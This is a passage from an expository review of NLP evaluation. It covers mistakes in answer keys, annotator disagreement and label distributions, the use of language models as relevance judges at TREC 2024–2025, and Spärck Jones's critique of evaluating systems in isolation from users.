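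| 99% | 94.1% | 83% |

Nine out of ten errors counted against the weakest system are its own, so correcting the key would barely change a developer's idea of what needs work. Most of the errors counted against the strongest system come from mistakes in the key. These mistakes also make progress harder to see. A system that improves from 97% to 99% has eliminated two-thirds of its errors, but its measured errors fall by only about a quarter.

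A perfect system would score 95% on this test. A system could score higher only by repeating some of the key's mistakes, which it can learn to do if the training data contains the same ones.

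## When a text has more than one right reading

The people who corrected TACRED and CoNLL-2003 assumed that every item had one right label. This assumption clearly holds for a company that the old key listed as a person. It holds less clearly for the "native of Potomac", because two careful projects adopted opposite rules about whether to count the man as living there.

A single answer key rests on four assumptions, any of which can fail without the others:

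- Each item has one correct answer.
- The answer is the same for every reader and every purpose.
- Any competent annotator can replace any other.
- Disagreement between annotators is noise, which means that somebody has made a mistake.

Adjudication hides these failures, because it usually leaves one answer per item whether or not anyone was wrong.

### The engine and the boxcar

In *The Reliability of Anaphoric Annotation, Reconsidered* (2005), Poesio and Artstein had 18 students mark what each expression referred to in a dialogue about railway shipments. One speaker wants engine E2 to take a boxcar to Corning to pick up oranges, and adds that "while it's there it should pick up the tanker". Six students took the first "it" to be the engine, three took it to be the boxcar, and nine marked it as ambiguous between the two.

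More careful reading would not settle whether the speaker meant the engine or the boxcar. The two are travelling together, so the plan is the same either way, and the speaker probably never chose between them. Massimo Poesio has used the term "justified sloppiness" for cases where a speaker can leave a reference open because the candidates are parts of one larger thing. An answer key could list both readings, as MUC's keys did for equally good answers, but only if the annotators notice the ambiguity. Half of these students did not mark it, although their instructions told them how to.

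Poesio and Artstein counted 35 careless judgments out of 1,296 in the first half of the dialogue and attributed the other disagreements to real ambiguity. They admit the count was subjective, and in later work on written text, Poesio found a much larger share of mistakes.

*A Crowdsourced Corpus of Multiple Judgments and Disagreement on Anaphoric Interpretation* (Poesio, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2019) uses data from Phrase Detectives, an online game in which players decide what an expression refers to and vote on each other's answers. The corpus has about 20 judgments for each of 108,000 expressions, and players gave more than one reading to 64.3% of them. But when two experts checked about 900 expressions in two Grimm fairy tales, they judged only about 9% to be truly ambiguous. In one example, Little Red-Cap sees pretty flowers growing everywhere and leaves the path "to look for flowers".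 Eight players thought these were the flowers she had seen, six thought they were the nosegay she had imagined giving her grandmother, and five thought they were flowers that had not been mentioned before.

Poesio (2019), in *Disagreements in Anaphoric Annotation*, also reports the causes of some 20,000 disagreements in OntoNotes, the data behind the coreference tasks of 2011 and 2012:

| Cause | Share of disagreements |
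|---|---|
| Unclear text, or a real dispute about what it refers to | 31% |
| Annotator error | 25% |
| Unclear guidelines, or no way to record the right answer | 36.5% |
| Limits of the annotation software | 7.5% |

So about two-thirds of the disagreement was noise, and better rules or software could have removed much of it. The rest affected about 7% of all expressions, which is larger than the gap in scores between many competing systems.

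### Disagreements that more readers do not settle

Entailment should produce more disagreement than coreference, since the task's organisers deliberately left its definition to ordinary readers' judgment. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested whether the disagreements were just noise. They took 100 pairs of sentences from each of five datasets, including the 2006 entailment challenge, and had 50 online workers rate each pair on a slider from definitely false to definitely true. Removing unreliable workers and unusable ratings left 496 pairs, with an average of 39 ratings each.

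If a pair has one true answer and people miss it by varying amounts, their ratings should cluster around a single value. A difficult pair would still have one cluster, but a wider one. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set ten ratings aside and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one with as many curves as the ratings seemed to need. They then compared how well the two models predicted the ten ratings. A second cluster that had appeared by chance would not improve the predictions.

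One curve was enough for most pairs. But 20% of pairs had a second cluster with more than a fifth of the weight, and where the two models differed, the mixture nearly always predicted the new ratings better. Readers disagreed in one of these pairs about whether swatting something has to be forceful, and in another about whether what a person "confesses" must be true.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether people disagree only because a single sentence gives them too little context. They built new pairs and showed them as single words, as sentences, and with a full paragraph of context. Extra context did not bring readers closer together. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Longer texts are more tiring to judge, which could explain some of the increase. But tired readers should scatter their ratings at random, and the evidence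 for separate clusters also grew between words and sentences, although it did not grow further with paragraphs.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 items to build a dataset called ChaosNLI. About two-thirds of the items come from SNLI and MNLI, two large entailment datasets whose original keys used a majority vote among five people. From these, they chose items on which only three of the five had agreed. Workers had to pass an entry test, and about one in ten of the items they saw was a hidden check with a known answer.

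Here are two of the pairs in shortened form:

| Text | Hypothesis | Original five labels | New hundred labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman with headphones on sits on a bench | She is listening to music | 3 entailed, 2 neutral | 7 entailed, 93 neutral |
| At sunrise a person glides along under a huge parachute | The person is falling to safety | 3 entailed, 2 neutral | 50 entailed, 50 neutral |

The original votes on the headphones and the parachute looked identical. More readers settled the question about the headphones, although the new workers' training may also have taught them a stricter standard. Another hundred readers would probably not settle the question about the parachute.

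The majority answer changed for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs, about what one would expect from such small votes. If 60% of all readers favour an answer, a majority of five readers will choose the other one 32% of the time, and a majority of a hundred about 2% of the time. But these pairs were unusually contentious, and the changes amount to only about 4% and 5% of the full development sets.

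### Experts and other readers

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) argued more broadly against the single answer. They had medical experts and online workers label the relation between two terms in a sentence, such as a drug and a disease. One sentence said a physician was the first to identify "the relationship between hemophilia and hemophilic arthropathy", a joint disease. The experts marked the relation as causal because they knew the first condition causes the second. The online workers read the sentence more literally and marked no relation.

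Either answer could be right, depending on the purpose. A database of medical facts can use the experts' answer, but a test of what a program can learn from the sentence needs the other one. Competent annotators were not interchangeable here, and even the experts agreed with each other on only 30% of the sentences. Answers may also change with time. Aroyo and Welty suggest that annotators might have labelled Osama bin Laden a hero in the 1990s and a terrorist after 2001.

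They also object to the usual remedy of writing more detailed guidelines. ACE's 2002 rules treated geographic relations as static, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming "here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital" counted as locating her in the capital. Such a rule makes annotators agree on an answer that many of them would not have given on their own.

Aroyo and Welty propose to keep all the answers and use the disagreement to measure how clear each sentence is. Several workers label the sentence, and each can choose more than one relation. The clarity score is then:

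clarity = largest count / √(sum of the squared counts)

Workers read a sentence saying that people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus when antibiotics were in short supply. They were divided over whether this meant that antibiotics treat typhus or prevent it. If eight workers chose "treats" and six chose "prevents", the clarity would be 8/√(64 + 36), or 0.80. A sentence on which all workers agree scores 1. A system loses less for a mistake on an unclear sentence. In the experiments, the pattern of answers became stable at about 15 workers per sentence.

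This is a sensible use of disagreement, but Aroyo and Welty go further and claim that, outside mathematics, truth is "entirely relative". Their experiments do not support this. They report that the crowd was right 81% of the time and the experts 79%, but calculating those figures requires deciding which answers are correct. They also exclude workers who consistently disagree with everyone else. Some of their examples suggest bad labels rather than several truths. Most experts could not tell from a sentence whether a drug "caused" a condition or had it as a "side effect", which is a good reason to merge the two labels.

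### What it means to beat the human score

Suppose a test consists of yes-or-no questions, and on each one 60% of readers give one answer and 40% give the other. The organisers put the majority answer in the key. A system that always picks the majority answer scores 100%, while readers score 60% on average.

The system has learned which reading is more popular, so it appears to understand the texts far better than people do. It may have no information about them that an ordinary reader lacks, and it may be unable to recognise the other reading, which two readers in five consider correct.

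The system also agrees with a random reader more often (60%) than two random readers agree with each other (0.6² + 0.4², or 52%), even if nobody makes a careless mistake. The readers say what they think a text means, while the system predicts what most people will say. For a fair comparison, the readers would also have to predict the majority answer.

Real results show the same effect. BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, matched the original SNLI key on 89% of Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's pairs, but the majority judgment of their new raters matched it on only 79%. Some of that gap may come from the slider, which the original annotators had not used. On the pairs from the 2006 challenge, however, the raters did better than BERT, 69% to 46%.

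Nie and colleagues had a second group of a hundred people label 200 items from each part of their dataset. On the MNLI items, this is how often the second group's majority and the most accurate model, RoBERTa-large, matched each key:

| Key | Second group's majority | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| Original key, from five labels | 66% | 67% |
| New key, from a hundred labels | 86% | 64% |

With the original key, the model seems to match people, and with the new one it is 22 points behind.

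When the answer key is a majority vote among readers, people score 100% on every question where they all agree, so a system can outscore them only on questions where some readers made a mistake or saw a different meaning. Outscoring people on such a test is therefore weak evidence of superhuman understanding. This does not apply to answers that someone can check independently, such as a computer program or a mathematical proof, because a system can then be right when most people are wrong.

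### Keeping every answer

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022), Barbara Plank takes a more moderate view than Aroyo and Welty. She accepts that a single truth makes sense for questions such as whether an image contains a bird or what the capital of Italy is, but often not for questions such as whether a comment is toxic. She calls plausible differences between annotators on such questions "human label variation", because "disagreement" suggests that only one side can be right. She distinguishes this variation from errors such as lapses of attention.

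Plank first asks researchers to publish every annotator's labels, even if only for a small part of the data, along with information about the annotators and how they worked. Others can then build whatever answer key they need. She also points out that most papers proposing methods for learning from label variation still tested them against a single answer, so any gain in predicting the variation would have gone unnoticed.

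The alternative is for a system to predict what share of readers will choose each answer. Cross-entropy is a common score for such predictions. If p is the share of readers who chose an answer and q is the probability the system gave it, then:

cross-entropy = −Σ p × ln(q)

The sum covers all the possible answers, and lower scores are better. The Manhattan distance is simpler, since it just adds up the differences between p and q. For a question that 60% of readers answer with yes and 40% with no, the two scores are:

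| System's prediction | Picks the majority answer | Cross-entropy | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% yes, 40% no | Yes | 0.67 | 0 |
| 45% yes, 55% no | No | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| 90% yes, 10% no | Yes | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 100% yes | Yes | infinite | 0.80 |

An accuracy score would mark only the second system wrong, even though its prediction was closer to the readers' answers than those of the two confident systems. Cross-entropy is awkward too, because a perfect prediction scores 0.67 here but would score 0 on a question where all the readers agreed, and a single overconfident answer can ruin a system's average.

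Nie and colleagues used another measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 to 1. Two groups of a hundred people were only 0.06 to 0.07 apart on the SNLI and MNLI items. The best models were 0.22 away from the human answers on SNLI and 0.31 away on MNLI, where giving every label the same probability would have scored 0.30. Larger models were more accurate but not consistently closer to the spread of human answers. All these models date from 2018 to 2020, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems, but they show that a model can learn to pick the majority answer without learning how divided people are. Voorhees found that TREC's rankings hold up when the assessors change, but rankings can still change when the score measures something different. DistilBERT, the least accurate model on the SNLI and MNLI items, came first on both by a measure closely related to cross-entropy.

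### Learning with Disagreements

A series of shared tasks called Learning with Disagreements, or LeWiDi, has turned these ideas into a competition. The first, in 2021, combined six datasets, including images, and few groups submitted results. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) explains that the second dealt only with subjective questions, such as whether a text was offensive or misogynistic, and that training on merged labels is "obviously inappropriate" for such questions. Thirty teams submitted predictions for this second task.

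*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition of the LeWiDi shared task, which attracted 15 teams. It used four datasets, on sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and entailment. One task was to predict the spread of annotators' answers for an item, and the other was to predict how each annotator would label it.

Annotators can disagree widely, as the paraphrase data shows. Four people rated pairs of questions from −5 to 5 by how close they were in meaning. For "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?", they gave −3, −1, 4 and 5. The average, 1.25, doesn't reflect any of their judgments.

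The organisers dropped cross-entropy. They used the Manhattan distance for irony and a version of it for entailment, but on a rating scale that distance ignores how many points off a prediction is. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the predicted ratings must move to match the real ones. In the sarcasm data, Steve says "hi!" and gets the reply "hi", which four people rated 1, 1, 2 and 3 for sarcasm on a scale of 1 to 6. If a system predicts that everyone will choose 2, half of its prediction has to move down one point and a quarter has to move up one, for a distance of 0.75. If it predicts that everyone will choose 6, the distance is 4.25.

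The table compares the best result on each dataset with a baseline that gave every item the most common answer or spread of answers from the training data. Lower scores are better, and scores can't be compared across rows.

| Dataset | Spread of answers: best | Spread of answers: baseline | Individual annotators: best | Individual annotators: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.746 | 1.170 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
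| Irony | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Paraphrase | 0.983 | 3.231 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Entailment | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

The overall winner, Opt-ICL, gave a large language model examples of each annotator's earlier labels. The top three teams all predicted each annotator's labels first and then combined these predictions into a distribution. Information such as annotators' age and gender barely improved Opt-ICL's results, although another team found nationality and ethnicity useful. Annotators' labels on other items were generally a better guide than their demographic group.

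Predictions of individual annotators' labels were best for paraphrase and entailment, where the same four people labelled every item and explained their choices. An explanation can reveal the label it supports, so these results may not carry over to annotators who give only a label. The irony data had 506 annotators, and only the winning team predicted their labels significantly better than the baseline.

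Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so nobody knows how well the systems would predict a new annotator's judgments. The spreads are also uncertain, because four people are too few to show how readers in general would divide. A system that matches those four exactly may have learned their particular habits.

### The case for one answer

Scoring a system against a spread of answers assumes that the spread is worth predicting. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes a project in which workers disagreed about inferences even though usually only one label was correct, because they had trouble imagining a scenario other than the obvious one. A system that predicted their spread of answers would reproduce their mistakes.

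Errors must therefore be separated from real differences, and a vote cannot do this, since a lone dissenter may be careless or may have seen something the others missed. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) instead had four annotators label 500 pairs from ChaosNLI and explain each label, which produced 1,933 explanations. All four then judged whether each explanation supported its label. According to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), they did this two months later, under blind conditions.

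If an annotator rejects her own explanation for a label, the label was probably a mistake. If she and the others accept the explanation, the label is a reasonable reading even if nobody else chose it. This works better than counting votes, but it took 7,732 further judgments for only 500 pairs. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether software could find the errors, and GPT-4 did best, though not as well as people.

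Cost is a strong argument for a single answer key. Nie and colleagues paid up to 50 cents for ten labels. At that rate, a hundred labels per item cost up to $5, compared with 25 cents for five, so the same budget covers one-twentieth as many items. For questions that nearly everyone answers the same way, the extra labels would add almost nothing.

Using a spread of answers also requires a short, fixed list of possible answers. Entailment has three labels, but there is no such list for a MUC template or a summary, and two people may fill in the same template differently in a dozen places. For these tasks, it is more practical to allow for different readings by listing alternative answers, as MUC did, or by using several human summaries, as the Pyramid method does.

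A single key also makes results easy to compare, because everyone can see what a score of 80% means and check any answer marked wrong. A distance of 0.42 is harder to interpret. But organisers who want a single key can still publish the labels behind it with almost no extra work. Readers can then derive the key themselves and also see the original labels, which can't be recovered from the key.

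## Language models as assessors

Human judgments are expensive even when organisers want only one for each item. For a typical TREC track, NIST employs about six contractors for two to four weeks and must train and monitor them, according to Soboroff's *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024). Since 2023 researchers have been testing a cheaper substitute called a model assessor, a language model that grades documents or answers. Soboroff, who works at NIST but gives only his own views, thinks this is a mistake.

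### What the model receives and returns

A program inserts a query and one passage into a fixed prompt that defines the grades, sends the prompt to the model, and reads the grade from the reply. A common scale for passages is 0 (not relevant), 1 (related), 2 (highly relevant) and 3 (perfectly relevant). The program repeats this for every passage in the pool, and the scoring software then uses the grades the same way it would use a human assessor's.

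A team at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, described such a method in *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023) but released no software. Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues rebuilt it as an open-source toolkit in *UMBRELA* (2024), and TREC then adopted the toolkit. *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025) reports comparable results with DeepSeek V3 and worse results with smaller models.

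Researchers check a model assessor in two ways. They compare its grades with a person's item by item, often using kappa, and they compare the rankings of systems that the two sets of grades produce, using Kendall's tau. The second figure can be high when the first is low. Suppose that three systems each return ten different documents, and that a person and a model both mark all thirty as relevant or not:

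| System | Relevant to the person | Relevant to the model | Relevant to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The model and the person both put A first and C last, so tau is 1. But for each system the model accepted three documents that the person rejected, and rejected one that the person accepted. They agree on only 18 of the 30 documents, and kappa is (0.60 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48), or 0.23.

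The ranking is unchanged because the model makes the same mistakes equally often for every system. If system C used this model to choose its documents, the model would probably accept all ten, and C would move from last place to first.

*Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (Keller, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) reports that UMBRELA's grades had a kappa of only 0.36 with the official ones on the 2019 Deep Learning collection and 0.35 on the 2020 collection. Upadhyay and colleagues nevertheless reported high correlations between system rankings.

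### UMBRELA at TREC 2024

In 2024 TREC started a track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which systems search a collection and then write an answer from what they find. The track had 301 queries and 113 million passages. The queries were new, so the correct judgments could not have been in any model's training data.

The organisers tried four ways of judging the search results: assessors alone, UMBRELA alone, assessors grading only the passages left after UMBRELA's filtering, and assessors correcting UMBRELA's grades. The rankings of 75 runs by UMBRELA alone and by assessors alone had a tau of 0.89. The two mixed methods came no closer to the fully manual ranking. The organisers concluded that UMBRELA could replace manual judgments for comparing runs. Soboroff co-wrote the study, despite his advice elsewhere.

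Clarke and Dietz reject this conclusion in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (2024). They point out that Guglielmo Faggioli and colleagues had already obtained a tau of 0.86 in 2023 with GPT-3.5, an older model. In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), Faggioli's group described a range of ways for people and models to share the work but still argued against giving up human assessors.

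Clarke and Dietz also show that weak runs inflate the figure, because any assessor can tell a very bad system from a good one. Tau was about 0.85 among the best 60 runs but 0.51 among the best 20, so the model and the assessors disagreed about which system was better in 24% of those pairs. Agreement matters most among the best runs, because researchers mostly use a test collection to show that a new method beats the best existing ones.

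In *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2024) also found that model judgments ranked the top systems unfairly and produced many statistically significant differences that human judgments did not confirm.

The figure of 0.51 is uncertain because people judged only 27 of the queries, and good systems are hard to separate with so few. Clarke and Dietz do not report how well a second group of people would have agreed with the first about the same 20 runs, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the model.

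### Automatic nuggets

The 2024 track also had to score written answers of up to 400 words. *The Great Nugget Recall* describes AutoNuggetizer, a program that automates both steps of the nugget method.

To create the nuggets, GPT-4o reads the passages that UMBRELA has graded 1 or higher. It starts with an empty list and updates it as it goes, keeping at most 30 facts of one to twelve words each. It then labels each fact vital or okay, and the program keeps the first 20. In the second step, GPT-4o reads a system's answer and decides whether it supports each nugget fully, partly or not at all. One query was about the part that African rulers played in the triangular slave trade. These are five of its nuggets, with the labels for one answer:

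| Nugget | Importance | Support in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers captured people and sold them to Europeans | Vital | Full |
| Rulers fought wars to take more captives | Vital | None |
| Rulers traded captives for firearms | Vital | Partial |
| The trade could not have been so large without them | Vital | Full |
| Slavery within Africa increased | Okay | Partial |

The main score is the share of vital nuggets with full support. If these were the whole list, it would be 2/4, or 0.50. Unlike the original method, it does not penalize length.

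NIST's assessors checked the program on 45 runs. For 36 topics they edited nuggets that GPT-4o had drafted, which took about an hour per topic. For 20 others they wrote the nuggets themselves, which took about two and a half hours per topic. They then compared every answer with the nuggets by hand. The fully automatic ranking had a tau of 0.887 with the ranking from edited nuggets, but only 0.727 with the ranking from nuggets they had written themselves.

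Part of that gap comes from the smaller number of topics, since tau also fell, to 0.826, when the researchers used only 20 of the topics with edited nuggets. The rest may come from anchoring, because assessors who start from a model's draft probably end up with a list more like the model's.

Agreement was much weaker on single topics, with average correlations between 0.36 and 0.54, so a developer cannot use the automatic scores to find out why a system failed on a particular question. When people edited the nuggets and the model only did the matching, the average correlation on single topics rose from 0.49 to 0.66.

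### 22 narratives in 2025

In its second year, the track replaced short queries with "narratives" of two or three sentences. One is about athletes' pay, inclusion, the culture and business of sport, and the effects of new equipment and training. According to *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), the organisers generated the narratives automatically from groups of related queries because writing them by hand was too cumbersome. Two language models then split each narrative into at most ten parts, and people corrected the lists.

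A passage got a grade of 2 for covering one part, 3 for covering two or three, and 4 for covering four or more. The prompt for the model assessors also included a rule to take off one grade for irrelevant extra material, or two if there was a lot. The scale for human assessors, as the overview describes it, has no such rule, which could account for some of the disagreements between human and model assessors.

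NIST's assessors had time for only 22 of the 105 narratives. They chose those 22 by preference and read documents only from each group's three highest-priority runs.

A separate task invited groups to submit relevance judgments instead of search results. The best model assessor, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, gave the same grade as the NIST assessors 34% of the time, with a kappa of 0.21. This is poor even for a five-grade scale. Another entry agreed with the assessors 32% of the time but had a kappa of zero, so it did no better than chance.

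The rankings agreed far better. Upadhyay and colleagues scored the 46 retrieval runs with the assessors' grades and again with those of an ensemble of models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The printed scores for the top 30 results give a tau of about 0.92 between the two rankings. The same ten runs lead both rankings, but tau among them is only about 0.51, as low as Clarke and Dietz found a year earlier. Six of the ten are within 0.013 points of each other on the assessors' grades, so 22 narratives may be too few to establish their true order.

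For written answers, agreement was again weakest when models did everything. On the main nugget score, it was strongest when models only matched answers to nuggets that people had edited. In 2024, GPT-4o was stricter than the assessors, finding full support for 27% of the edited nuggets compared with their 36%. In 2025, GPT-4.1 was more lenient than the assessors on all 20 runs that both had scored, and raised the best run's score from 0.39 to 0.48. Organisers therefore cannot measure a model's bias once and subtract it from later scores.

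### The Million Large Language Models track

Another new track in 2025 relied on a model for all its final grades. Participants had to predict which of 1,131 "expert" language models would answer a question best. Kanoulas, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models Track* that the experts were the same model with access to different sets of documents.

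NIST's assessors wrote 50 questions that GPT-4o and two smaller models had answered badly, although the collection contained a good answer. The assessors were then to judge a pool of answers from the experts that participants ranked highest. Kanoulas and colleagues write that this plan was "not fully implemented". They give no specific reason, but mention difficulties in establishing the data in the track's first year.

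Instead, NIST supplied correct answers to 37 of the questions, and GPT-5 compared every expert's answer with them on a scale from 0 to 2. Only 16 questions received an acceptable answer from any expert, so the results are based on those 16, well below the 25 topics that Buckley and Voorhees considered a minimum for search experiments. But people had written the reference answers, so GPT-5 had information that the participants' systems lacked, which is relevant to Soboroff's objection to model assessors.

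### A judge that is also a search system

Soboroff argues that judging and searching are the same problem. A search system predicts which documents are relevant, and so does a model assessor. If researchers trusted the model's predictions, they could let it grade every document and use the result as their search engine. This search engine would be slow and expensive, but Soboroff expects better hardware and smaller models to solve that.

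When a model's predictions serve as the answer key, no system can score higher than one that reproduces them. Suppose ten documents are relevant and the model assessor wrongly rejects one of them. A system that returns only the other nine has perfect precision and recall, while a better system that returns all ten has a precision of 9/10. A new language model that judges relevance more accurately than the assessor will therefore lose points for correct judgments that differ from the key.

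Soboroff had seen something similar in an experiment published in 2001, in which he treated documents picked at random from TREC's pools as the relevant ones. This made the best systems look like the worst. Javed Aslam and Robert Savell later explained that his random key favoured documents that many systems had found, whereas the best systems did well by finding documents that others had missed. A key made from systems' output therefore measures how much a new system resembles those systems.

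Soboroff accepts that human judgments also impose a ceiling, but he considers human performance the right ideal for a tool that serves people. His argument supports a weaker conclusion than the title of his paper suggests. It shows that no system can score above the key, but systems well below that ceiling can still be ranked correctly. The problem arises when the best systems are about as good as the judge or make the same mistakes. In 2024 both were likely, since participants could use the same models as the organisers.

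Clarke and Dietz demonstrate this circularity with a run that Clarke's university, Waterloo, submitted to the 2024 track to subvert the automatic scores. The team collected the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary runs and had GPT-4o grade and compare them. The resulting run ranked fifth under UMBRELA's grades and 28th under the human assessors' grades.

They also simulated what would happen if every group used UMBRELA as its last step. They reordered all the submitted runs by UMBRELA's grades and scored them twice, once with the same grades and once with the assessors'. These are the correlations between the two rankings:

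| Runs compared | As submitted | After reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Best 60 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Best 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Best 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Best 10 | not given | 0.38 |
| Best 5 | not given | −0.40 |

Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA's grades, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with the assessors'.

This is close to a worst case, because the simulated systems used exactly the grades that later scored them. The figure for the best five also depends on only ten pairs of runs. Still, this could happen without any group cheating. UMBRELA is a poor judge of other good search methods because it is a good search method itself. Reordering also improved the runs by the human grades, so any sensible developer would want to do it, and TREC's rules generally allow it.

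### Generous grades

Many model assessors give higher grades than people do. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on the Deep Learning collections of 2019 and 2020. On the four-grade scale, the models overrated between 45% and 67% of the passages, mostly by calling irrelevant ones somewhat relevant. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right, so their confidence does not show which grades a person should check.

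Yu and colleagues also had the models choose the better of two passages, then asked again with the order reversed. In 24% to 45% of pairs, the choice changed with the order. When a model picked the same passage both times, it was right in 85% to 93% of cases.

Larger models can have the same problem, but not all of them do. Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, found that some models accepted documents too readily, while larger and newer ones were too cautious. In the 2023 study from Bing, the model rejected 44% of a sample of documents, while TREC's assessors rejected 33%. Saha, Mitra and Dutta also asked models to mark the relevant parts of Wikipedia articles that people had already marked. The models had particular trouble when only a short passage in a long article was relevant.

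Generous grading would do little harm to a ranking if it applied equally to all systems, as in the example of systems A, B and C. It does harm when it depends on a feature that is more common in some systems' results than in others'. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025), by Marwah Alaofi and colleagues, showed that models often label irrelevant passages as relevant when they contain the words of the query. That would reward systems that match words over systems that match meanings, much as TREC's shallow pools did. Yu and colleagues found that passage length also matters, since grades fell when a program shortened passages without changing their meaning.

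Using several models may not help much. Those with similar training may make the same mistakes, so they may be less able than independent human readers to correct each other. Keller and colleagues cite research in which language models agreed closely with one another, and warn that this could give a biased picture of relevance. At TREC 2025, an ensemble the organisers entered in the judging task matched the assessors' grades 27% of the time, less often than gpt-oss-120b did alone.

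Clearer instructions help more. Many prompts contain only the query, whereas TREC's assessors traditionally had a description and a narrative as well. Keller and colleagues had language models write these missing parts for the web queries of the 2019 and 2020 collections, and then had four open models grade the passages:

| Collection | Relevant, query only | Relevant, full topic | Relevant according to people |
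|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 71% | 60% | 44% |
| 2020 | 63% | 51% | 32% |

The four models also agreed with each other more often when given the full topic. On the 2019 collection, gpt-oss-120b had a kappa of 0.41 with the official human grades when given only the query, and 0.37 when given a topic that a model had written from the query alone. Kappa rose to 0.46 when the model that wrote the topic had also been given one relevant and one irrelevant document. So the extra text seems to have improved agreement with people mainly when it drew on human judgments.

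On an older collection, gpt-oss-120b reached 0.56 with the original, human-written topics and no more than 0.44 with artificial ones. An assessor's written description of what she is looking for still provides information that a model cannot easily reconstruct.

### What organisers gain

Despite these faults, model assessors can grade far more than people can, and more cheaply. At TREC 2024, AutoNuggetizer scored answers to all 301 queries, while the human assessors finished 56. The 2023 study from Bing found that model judgments of web results were more accurate than those of any outside contractor and many times cheaper.

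Models can also grade documents from outside the pool when a new system finds them after the assessors have finished. In 2007 Stefan Büttcher and colleagues, including Soboroff, trained a program on TREC's judgments to do this. Soboroff still approves of the method because the program had learned from human judgments on the same topics, and the systems it measured had not seen those judgments.

Human assessors are not a fixed standard either. Alaofi and colleagues note that a judge may consider one document very relevant until a better one appears, then grade similar documents more strictly. UMBRELA's tau of 0.89 in 2024 is about the same as Parry's group found between new and official human judgments, although the collections and systems were different. By that measure, replacing a human assessor with UMBRELA changes a ranking about as much as using a different person.

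This is the best argument for model assessors, but it holds only if a model's mistakes are like the disagreements between people. Those disagreements tend to average out over many topics, but a model's mistakes can favour systems built on the same model, and adding topics will not remove that advantage. Model assessors are therefore safer for comparing systems that do not use language models, or for telling good systems from bad ones, than for ranking the best systems.

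### Dividing the work

Most proposals now divide the work between people and models. The nugget experiments favour having people decide what a good answer should contain and a model check each answer against their list. Matching answers to the list takes up much of the assessors' time, and every new run adds more of it.

Rikiya Takehi and colleagues, whose method Saha and colleagues describe, instead divide the documents between the model and people. They use a few human grades to work out how far to trust the model's scores, then accept the grades that look certain and send the doubtful ones to people. The first step is essential because Yu's models gave wrong grades with high confidence.

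Soboroff would let models produce rough training data, help analyse how people use search systems, and check for assessors' mistakes. He is wary of having the model suggest corrections, because people trust computers more than they should. The same concern applies when assessors edit nuggets drafted by a model.

All these arrangements need some human judgments, and TREC is no longer certain to have them. NIST has warned that it cannot predict what resources it will have for manual assessment.

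## Testing without users

A TREC score rates a list of search results, whether people or language models judge the documents. A list can score well without making anyone's work easier. In 2001 Karen Spärck Jones, one of the two people who proposed pooling, argued that the American evaluations had this weakness in every task they covered, but that it did far more harm in some tasks than in others.

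### Which tasks have a core?

The evaluations tested systems in isolation from their users and the users' purposes. This makes sense if a task has a core, something a system must do well whatever it is used for. Spärck Jones thought that tasks differed greatly in this respect, and that scores resembling precision and recall made them look more alike than they were.

Transcribing speech has the clearest right answer, because a person said certain words and the transcript either contains them or does not. But few people want a transcript for its own sake. Suppose a traveller asks "Do you have trains after six?" and an enquiry system catches only the first four words. It asks what the traveller wants to know, and the traveller replies "Trains after six on Sundays" and gets the times. With a perfect transcript, the system would have given the times at once, but the traveller would then have had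 to ask about Sundays, so the conversation would have taken the same number of turns.

Retrieval has a core too, since any search system should find relevant documents. But people learn as they read, and TREC's assessors judge each document as if the searcher had read none of the others. Suppose a system ranks two relevant documents fifth and tenth, and both contain similar paragraphs on laser printing. Swapping them would not change the score, although someone who had read the fifth might no longer need the tenth. Spärck Jones considered the basic search methods solid by 2001. At the depths people read to, precision had levelled off at 30 to 40%, and even laborious manual queries reached only about 50%. She wanted researchers to stop chasing small gains in average precision and find out what searchers were doing.

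How good a translation needs to be depends on the reader. A rough English version of a Japanese title is good enough for someone skimming the literature, but a translated contract has to keep its legal force.

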